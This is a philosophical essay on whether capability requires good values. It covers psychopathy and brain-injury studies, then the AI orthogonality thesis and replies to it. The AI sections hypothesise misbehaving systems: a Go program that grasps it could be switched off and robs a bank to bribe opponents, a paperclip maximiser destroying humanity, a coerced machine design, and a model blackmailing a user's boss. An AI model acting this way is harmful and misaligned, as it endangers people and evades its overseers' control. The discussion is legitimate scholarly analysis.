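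The results are mixed. In *Punishment and psychopathy* (2015), Gregory, Blair and colleagues scanned the brains of 50 men: 12 violent offenders with psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder, 20 violent offenders with only the personality disorder, and 18 men who had committed no offence. They used a PCL-R threshold of 25 for psychopathy, as European researchers often do. The men saw pairs of pictures and learned by trial and error which picture in each pair won 100 points and which lost 100. The researchers then swapped the winning and losing pictures without warning.

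The psychopathic offenders made no more errors than the others and were no slower. But activity in their posterior cingulate cortex and anterior insula rose more in response to punished errors than it did in the other groups. Gregory and colleagues take this as evidence against the common belief that psychopaths are simply insensitive to punishment. They also explain that this version of the task was designed to be easy enough to keep differences in performance small, so the equal scores don't show that psychopaths learn normally. Earlier studies with harder tasks had found that they learn poorly from losses.

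De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, compared 17 violent offenders who had both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy with 28 who had only antisocial personality disorder and 21 non-offenders. Both groups of offenders were about equally bad at learning from punishment. This suggests that the difficulty comes with a violent and disorderly life, whether or not the person is also cold. However, *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* summarises research in which callous and unemotional traits in particular were associated with poor learning from punishments and losses.

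Coldness towards others may be linked to a specific weakness in learning from bad outcomes, though the evidence is much less consistent than the philosophical arguments built on it. An embezzler with this weakness, for example, wouldn't learn from near misses, so he would eventually be caught and join the prison population that researchers sample.

### Patients who know what to do

Brain injuries allow a different comparison, because they can change someone who was both capable and decent. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, an accountant with a family and a good reputation. When he was 35, surgery to remove a tumour damaged his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored far above average on intelligence tests. But he went bankrupt after going into business with a man others had warned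 him about, lost one job after another and divorced twice. He could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. Yet he could still say what someone in a difficult hypothetical situation, social or moral, ought to do.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) designed the Iowa gambling task to reproduce this kind of failure in the laboratory. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each from one of four decks. Every card wins the player money, but some also carry a loss.

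| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Won on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Won over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Lost over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all the decks and gradually settled on C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to A and B. In a second experiment, in 1997, three of the six patients could eventually explain which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Damasio's explanation is that healthy people get a bodily feeling of unease as they reach for a bad deck, even before they can say what is wrong with it, and that the patients no longer have this feeling.

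Later work has weakened this explanation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked healthy players more careful questions and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so they may not need a feeling to guide them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When they reordered the cards so that the losses came early, the patients did as well as anyone else. The patients may therefore have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay, which is a much narrower problem than indifference to the future.

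Mitchell, Colledge and colleagues gave the gambling task to psychopathic prisoners in 2002 and found that the prisoners also failed to learn to avoid the bad decks. In *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy* (2017), Coates draws on Damasio's work to defend moral rationalism. He thinks rationalists should admit that psychopaths' main defect is emotional, but add that emotions are part of how people respond to reasons. If so, someone without those emotions is also missing part of his capacity for reason.

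Coates's proposal is attractive and would probably have appealed to Aristotle, but a Humean can describe EVR just as easily. Hume said that reason alone moves nobody, and EVR, whose reasoning was excellent but whose passions were weakened, couldn't choose a restaurant. Both sides agree that he needed feeling to act sensibly. They disagree about whether that feeling counts as part of reason, and more brain scans won't settle the question.

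EVR's case also bears on whether someone can judge that he ought to do something without wanting to do it, which the earlier argument about depression left partly open. Wonderly reports Adina Roskies's argument that ventromedial patients still have normal moral beliefs but are no longer inclined to act on them. Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that answering questions about imaginary people is different from judging, in one's own life, that one ought to do something now. Their doubt is reasonable. Levy raises the same one about the prisoners who sorted moral rules correctly, and it would apply to almost any written test.

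Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two young adults who had injured the same part of the brain as these patients, but before they were sixteen months old. Both stole, lied and showed no remorse, and unlike EVR they also did badly at reasoning about moral problems. All three had decent upbringings, but EVR, whose feelings were intact during his, kept what he had learned, while the other two seem not to have learned it. Two cases prove little, but they fit Aristotle's view that people come to understand good ends by training their feelings. They also suggest that if Caligula had never cared for anyone, he might have found it a good deal harder to learn about grief than Gibbard's description implies.

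### Intelligence and dark traits

If moral concern were part of intelligence, people with less of it should score lower on intelligence tests. Psychologists have studied this mostly through the *dark triad* of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples and found that the average correlations between these traits and general mental ability were close to zero. They found no consistent support for two popular ideas, that exploitative people are unusually clever and that people exploit others to make up for not being clever.

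Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) looked at more studies of psychopathy and found a correlation with intelligence of −0.07. This is reliably different from zero but very small. Squaring it shows that differences in intelligence account for about 0.5% of the differences in psychopathy. The correlation was −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder, whose diagnosis depends more on a history of misconduct.

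Intelligence scores are almost unrelated to callousness. This is evidence against the view that bright people will see for themselves that they ought to be good, a view Aristotle didn't hold. He said that a ruined character doesn't impair a person's geometry, and an intelligence test is closer to geometry than to anything the embezzler did. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, estimated their prisoners' intelligence from a vocabulary test and a set of abstract patterns to complete.

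An intelligence score doesn't measure cleverness in Aristotle's sense either, because achieving one's aims takes patience, nerve and an ability to read people as well as quick reasoning. The man who robbed a petrol station for beer money and EVR might both have done well on the patterns. A test of cleverness would have to measure what people were trying to do with their lives and whether they managed it, without rewarding them for choosing easy aims. Nobody has a good test of this. Practical wisdom would be even harder to test, because the examiner would also need to know which aims were good.

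### Measuring wisdom

Some psychologists try to measure wisdom despite the difficulty. In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2020) proposed a two-part "common wisdom model" that they hoped researchers could agree on. The first part is a set of thinking habits, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other points of view and adapting to the context. The second is a set of moral aspirations, which include balancing one's own interests with other people's, caring about the truth and feeling a shared humanity with others.

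By this definition the embezzler isn't wise, and no experiment could show that he is. Even if he recognised the limits of his knowledge better than anyone in his profession, he would still lack the moral aspirations the definition requires. The definition may well capture what most people mean by "wisdom", but it can't be evidence for Aristotle's claim that wisdom requires virtue, because the researchers made virtue part of the definition.

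To find a link rather than build one into the measure, researchers would have to measure the thinking habits alone and then see how people with those habits treat others. Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017) came close to this in *Wise deliberation sustains cooperation*, using games in which each player can contribute money to a common fund or keep it. People often become more selfish in such games when they take time to think, but those who reasoned more wisely about conflicts in their own lives remained cooperative. This is evidence of a link, but the measure of wise reasoning gives credit for seeking compromise, which people who care about others are more likely to do. And since the tendency to cooperate is an average, some people could still consider every point of view and then steal.

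Kristján Kristjánsson, Blaine Fowers and Catherine Darnell have tried to measure practical wisdom as Aristotle understood it. They give it four functions: noticing what matters morally in a situation, weighing conflicting considerations, guiding decisions by a general idea of a good life, and bringing emotions into line with judgment. In *A Multifunction Approach to Assessing Aristotelian Phronesis* (2022), they combined existing tests and questionnaires for these functions. The scores fitted a statistical model with a single overall factor, and people who scored higher on that factor reported more helpful behaviour.

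The link with helpful behaviour is again partly built in, because one of the components is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. People who say that this matters to them would probably also say that they help others. The method also wouldn't detect the embezzler, because he knows how a good trustee would answer and has had years of practice in answering that way.

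Christian Miller, in *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (2021), doubts that practical wisdom is a single trait. Noticing that a client is ashamed, deciding between honesty and tact, and calming oneself down seem to be rather different abilities, and "practical wisdom" may just be a name for the collection. Kristjánsson and Fowers answer by comparing it with the decathlon. A decathlete needs ten separate skills, but he also has to combine them, since the muscle that helps him throw will slow him down in the 1,500 metres. A single statistical factor doesn't settle whether practical wisdom is one trait, because it shows only that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Children who do well in history also tend to do well in chemistry, even though these are different subjects.

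Miller's doubt creates a problem for Aristotelians. If the abilities are separate, a bad person could have most of them, much as Hursthouse allowed that a wicked man can have a great deal of worldly knowledge. The embezzler notices shame, weighs conflicting considerations and keeps his temper. He would lack only a good idea of how to live. Aristotelians therefore need a reason to think that this lack damages the other abilities, and the results on planning and intelligence don't provide one.

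### How far the evidence reaches

Psychological data can help show whether capable people without good values exist, but the data cover only human beings, not every possible agent. The best evidence for the Humean is that, in large samples, coldness towards others does not always go with poor planning. Nobody has yet described a person who had no good values of any kind and managed friendships, work and old age well, but researchers choose their samples in ways that make them unlikely to have met one.

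Experiments could help most with the question of skill. Blair's patients and the prisoners in the forced-choice study show why scores alone won't be enough, since two people can sort a list of wrongs equally well when one consults his own reactions and the other predicts the examiner's. It would help to test people in new situations where they have nobody to imitate. If callous people then misjudged what others needed, even when they stood to gain by getting it right, the honest trustee would have an ability that the embezzler lacks.

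No result of this kind could answer the error question. Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at finding ways to achieve one's goals, we can test the claim, and for some callous people it is probably false. If it means failing to respond to a reason that other people's suffering provides, a psychologist can record that the embezzler doesn't respond to the suffering, but she would already have to know that it gave him a reason.

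## Whether an artificial agent could be highly intelligent and have any goal at all

Psychologists study people, who all have human brains and mostly grew up with someone to care for them. An artificial agent, meaning a machine that chooses what to do to achieve a goal, might have had neither a human brain nor a caregiver. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. He thinks their minds, which seem very different to us, are close together among all possible minds. An artificial mind could be very different from both. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

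### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal" in the sense that if they were the perpendicular axes of a graph, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple machine may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stresses that the thesis is only about which agents are possible, not about how easily engineers could give a machine the goal they had in mind.

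Bostrom points out that the thesis resembles Hume's view. If Hume is right that no belief moves anyone without a desire, then even if a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that paperclips don't matter, that belief alone would not change what it wanted. But Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves. The agent might have a standing desire for paperclips that is strong enough to override any other motivation. It might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

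An Aristotelian will ask how an agent could understand the world extremely well and never form a true belief about what matters. Bostrom's answer depends on defining intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because philosophers often mean more by it. Parfit's man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly, so Bostrom would call him intelligent. Bostrom argues similarly that even if every fully rational agent would grasp moral truths and act on them, an agent could lack the faculty for grasping them and still be excellent at getting what it wants. He defines intelligence this way because he wants to predict what powerful machines would do, and a machine that plans well can have a great effect on the world whether or not it is rational in a fuller sense.

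The orthogonality thesis depends largely on defining intelligence as skill at finding means. That skill is very close to Aristotle's cleverness, so an Aristotelian or a Kantian could accept the thesis and still insist that the paperclip maker is mistaken about what is worth doing. Even under this definition the thesis could be false, because perhaps no agent could become good at predicting and planning everything that people deal with unless it cared about certain things. The thesis also goes further than Aristotle did. His villains want things like pleasure, which most of us can see some good in, whereas the sand counter might have been unable to tell Anscombe what was desirable about knowing the number of grains.

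### Making paperclips for pay

The main example in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article, is an offer from aliens to give us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out what to do. We would ask how many paperclips a plan would produce, look for one that would produce more, and keep eating in the meantime.

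None of this reasoning depends on why we want the paperclips. If we care only about money, a plan that yields *N* paperclips is worth a million times *N* to us, while to an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake, it is worth *N*. Multiplying the value of every plan by a million doesn't change which plan is best, so we and the agent can use the same reasoning.

The article's weak conclusion is that at least one possible agent makes paperclips for their own sake. Its strong conclusion is that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. According to the article, the strong conclusion would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the same defect made it worse at planning. People who made paperclips for pay would then have an advantage, since they could admit that paperclips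 are pointless and carry on. An Aristotelian who thinks that bad ends damage a person's other abilities would expect something like this.

The argument shows that wanting paperclips for themselves doesn't make it harder to reason about them. It is less convincing about where the skill comes from, because the people in the example also have all the usual human values. Some of them learned metallurgy out of curiosity, and they can run a factory together because they learned as children to get on with others. The article replies that an agent without curiosity could still do research, because research would lead to more paperclips. Anyone who thinks the agent would do worse without curiosity must have in mind a better plan for making paperclips, and a sufficiently intelligent agent would think of that plan too. This is right about an agent that already understands the world as well as we do,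 but it assumes that an agent could reach that understanding without curiosity.

In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to put the burden of proof on people who deny the thesis. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent whose goal was to be stupid would not stay highly intelligent for long. He defends a narrower version about highly intelligent agents, which excludes hopelessly complicated goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. If there were some other goal that no such agent could have, then no process of evolution or training could ever produce an agent with that goal, and even a society that badly wanted to build one, with vast resources and a million years, would fail. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and thinks we should reject them until someone names such a goal and explains why no highly intelligent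 agent could have it.

Armstrong also appeals to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Like the axioms of decision theory, AIXI works with any utility function, and no other agent could do better at maximising that function by more than a constant. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer could carry out its calculations. But he asks us to imagine it designing a more limited machine that could be built and would pursue the same goal. We can learn less from the model, however, about real agents, which have limited time and must decide what to ignore.

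Armstrong has a more practical suggestion for machines of roughly human ability. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything, and the gun doesn't make him less intelligent. Engineers could therefore combine the gunman and the victim in one machine, with a simple part that checks the results and threatens a capable part that wants to survive. The machine as a whole would then pursue whatever the simple part measured. An Aristotelian could reply that the capable part still has an ordinary end, staying alive.

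Armstrong is most persuasive when he argues against the idea that all very intelligent machines would arrive at the same morality. This idea implies that wicked designers who expected it to happen would always fail to prevent it, however hard they tried. He quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He finds it more plausible that there are a few goals such machines could not have. In his draft, he claims that if we can build machines of human-level intelligence, we can build them with any goal, but in the published version he claims only "an extremely broad spectrum of goals".

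### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis as Bostrom defines its terms. (This is Vincent Müller, not the Müller who writes about Aristotle.) They object to a well-known argument that uses it:

1. Artificial intelligence far beyond the human level is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
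3. So artificial intelligence might bring about the end of humanity.

They think "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first premise it means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill at reaching a given goal. They think the second premise is no longer credible if "intelligence" has the general sense in both, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. For example, a woman whose parents taught her to live for counting sand could ask herself why she bothered, and give it up.

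Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise if the instrumental sense is used throughout. When they wrote, programs could already beat any human player at chess and Go, but a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. They imagine a much improved Go program that realises this and also thinks of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. Why would it never occur to this program that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things are more important than Go? If the program can work out what else is relevant to its situation, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it could never see the relevance of reflecting on its goal.

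Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the instrumental sense is enough for both premises. He says that the Go program could consider these moral propositions but needn't come to believe them. A highly intelligent agent can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence makes it less likely to believe so. If by "better" the program means only "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is false, and the program is right to reject it.

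He explains reflection on goals in a similar way. If a paperclip maker considers whether to care about ecosystems instead, it can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard, it should almost always keep the goal it has. Häggström allows for exceptions that involve bargaining. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it found unless the paperclip maker agreed to care about ecosystems, and offer it 10¹⁷ paperclips for agreeing. The paperclip maker would then give up its final goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

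This is a good account of how an agent would reflect if it had one fixed final goal and knew exactly what it was. People seldom have such a goal, and Häggström regards our willingness to try out different aims as a sign of confusion. He thinks a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin is one of the closest human approximations to the paperclip maker's resolve. The addict is single-minded, but hardly anyone would choose him as an example of practical intelligence. The comparison gives some support to Müller and Cannon's view that the ability to reconsider one's ends is part of intelligence. But their argument also requires that an agent that reconsidered its ends would move towards good ones, which they don't show.

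Häggström admits that his reply has a gap. He interprets "better" in terms of the program's own goal, but the word may also have an objective sense. He thinks three claims would together defeat most of his argument: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't claim to refute the combination. He also concedes that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, and a highly intelligent agent could not have such a goal if the three claims were true.

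Intelligent agents that revised their goals might end up with one of a limited number of goals. Häggström credits Armstrong with intermediate possibilities like this one, in which agents neither all arrive at the same goal nor can keep almost any goal.

### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that critics of the thesis confuse an ability with a goal. A machine might be better than any human at saying what one ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on its answers, much like the embezzler, who could pass an exam in professional ethics.

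Critics of the thesis may also appeal to *moral internalism*. According to a strong form of this view, nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a highly intelligent machine would know them, it seems to follow that the machine would be motivated to act well. Dung takes this argument seriously because its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

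He replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what a machine will do. A machine might say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitating. An internalist can accept that this could happen, but will say that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgment. Dung calls this "not comforting".

His reply succeeds against anyone who hopes to derive good behaviour from a definition. But a follower of McDowell can accept all of it, and even that such a machine could outwit us, and would add that the machine, like the embezzler, fails to see what matters. The thesis about intelligence and goals doesn't settle whether the machine has this failing.

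Dung adds that a better objection would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. Peter Railton made a related suggestion in 2020, that responding well to evidence and responding well to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, engineers could not easily remove the ethical ability from a highly capable system without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Railton doesn't claim that a highly intelligent machine must be moral. He draws on cognitive deficits in psychopaths, though the research on planning gives him only limited support.

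Dung's evidence on the other side comes from *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to get more of a reward that its designers specify. The designers can choose almost any reward, and the program may become very good at getting it even when the result is senseless. Some programs trained on video games learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. But Dung leaves it open whether almost any reward could also teach a system to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. If only some rewards could, then great ability would place some limits on an agent's goals.

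### Promoting mathematics mathematically

The most developed Aristotelian response is Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026). He argues that rational people take part in *practices*, such as mathematics, art and friendship, rather than directing their actions at final goals. In these practices there is no sharp line between means and ends.

Grietzer thinks that a mathematician who chooses a problem because it seems to be "on to something" is doing good mathematics and helping to bring about more of it in a single act. He draws on an account of good mathematics by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao mentions many separate merits, such as elegant proofs and clear explanations, and says that work with one of them tends to lead to work with many of the others. He also says that the best work is part of a larger story, in which it builds on earlier achievements and leads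 to new ones. Grietzer therefore finds it misleading to describe the mathematician's work as a means to producing as much good mathematics as possible, or to say that she values good work for itself, whatever comes of it.

Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics mathematically, by proving and explaining things rather than bribing journal editors. Friends deepen a friendship by being good friends to each other. The formula works only if the best mathematics is usually also the mathematics that does most for the subject's future. Grietzer admits that the two match only roughly. For example, a billionaire might promise 100 billion dollars to mathematical research on condition that a famous mathematician does some long division by hand. The long division would do more for mathematics than most theorems, but it would not be excellent mathematics.

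He extends the idea to virtues such as kindness, and suggests how an agent might score its actions. It would give each action one score for how kind the action is and another for how much kindness it can expect from itself later if it acts this way, then add the two. Both scores have an upper limit, and the limit for future kindness is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 for present kindness and 4 for future kindness. A gentle conversation might score 8 + 1 = 9. A slightly brisker one that teaches the agent patience might score 7 + 3 = 10, so the agent would prefer it. But a cruel act that scored 2 for present kindness could never total more than 6, however much kindness it led to. An agent that only wanted as much kindness as possible would do the cruel act if the later benefits were large enough.

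Grietzer claims that this way of acting is natural, meaning, among other things, that it is stable and easy to learn. He also claims that it is often effective, even for someone who cares only about results. He gives the example of a government that sets up a secret police force to protect democracy and increases its budget whenever it reports finding an enemy. The police then have a reason to keep finding enemies, and may distort the policy they were supposed to serve. A government that promotes democracy only by democratic means doesn't run this risk. This is plausible, but it is an argument from examples, and Grietzer doesn't test whether machines that act this way would be more stable than others.

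Neither claim contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Grietzer gives us a reason to doubt that every capable agent must be like the paperclip maker, but he doesn't argue that no agent could simply maximise a goal. He grants that such optimisers "may well be a natural type of agent", and he adds in a note that we could describe even his mathematician as maximising expected utility, though her utility function would look unnatural.

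His formula doesn't guarantee good values either. In a blood feud, each killing gives the other family a motive for the next one, so revenge promotes revenge. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread themselves. Someone devoted to a good practice may also behave badly outside it. For example, the embezzler could care for his garden by the sea in the same way that the mathematician does mathematics.

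Grietzer sees a similar problem for an artificial mathematician, which might use up the Earth's resources to get more computing power. He thinks it plausible that mathematics has natural boundaries that exclude this, but he calls the question complex. He answers that people and machines should carry out all their practices kindly, honestly and carefully. Aristotle would have approved of this answer, but it implies that an agent's good values come from these virtues and not from its skill in mathematics.

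### Intelligence and the sense of what matters

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that an intelligence separated from values would be of little use in the real world. His argument relies on the *frame problem*, which he describes as the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. Even a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. Living things cope with a much more complicated world because natural selection has equipped them to notice what affects their survival. For example, an animal that bites into a bitter berry spits it out without working out the probability of poison. The taste is both a warning about the future and an evaluation of the berry. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

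This is a good reason not to treat AIXI as a model of real intelligence. It also gives some support to McDowell's idea that seeing a situation well includes seeing what is salient in it. But even if an agent needs *some* values to decide what to attend to, those values needn't be good. A paperclip maker might pick out iron ore as quickly as an animal picks out fruit. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars and coups to a drive for dominance that natural selection produced.

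It is also unclear whether the argument applies to systems that people train. Large language models learn from billions of documents how to continue a text plausibly. Heylighen says that they have no drives of their own, because they don't have to keep themselves alive, but that they absorb the values of the people who wrote the documents. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly add something like "wrong". He thinks a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible will never suggest human flesh as a raw material, since hardly anything in its training would make that a plausible next step. He therefore denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models.

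Heylighen's argument shows at most that language models pick up knowledge and values from the same documents. It doesn't show that they need those particular values to be intelligent, since different documents might have taught them different values. Such a model also has to learn more than how a decent person would continue a text. To continue a crime novel well, for example, it has to predict what an embezzler would do next. Heylighen accepts that a model might try to save a user's job by finding material with which to blackmail the user's boss, and says that developers have to train models not to do this. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that models will not produce unethical continuations.

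Part of his case even depends on separating intelligence from values. To reassure people who fear that machines will try to dominate us, he argues that a human-like ability to reason doesn't imply a human-like desire for power. Bostrom would agree, and would add that this ability doesn't imply human-like kindness either.

To show that the thesis fails for trained systems, researchers would need evidence that giving a capable system a cruel or pointless goal makes it worse at other things. Heylighen similarly predicts that forcing a language model to maximise a single quantity would make it less creative and adaptable, even in pursuing that quantity, but he reports no experiment that tests this. If he is right, this would count against giving a system one rigid goal, but a system with many different aims, all of them bad, might be as adaptable as any other.
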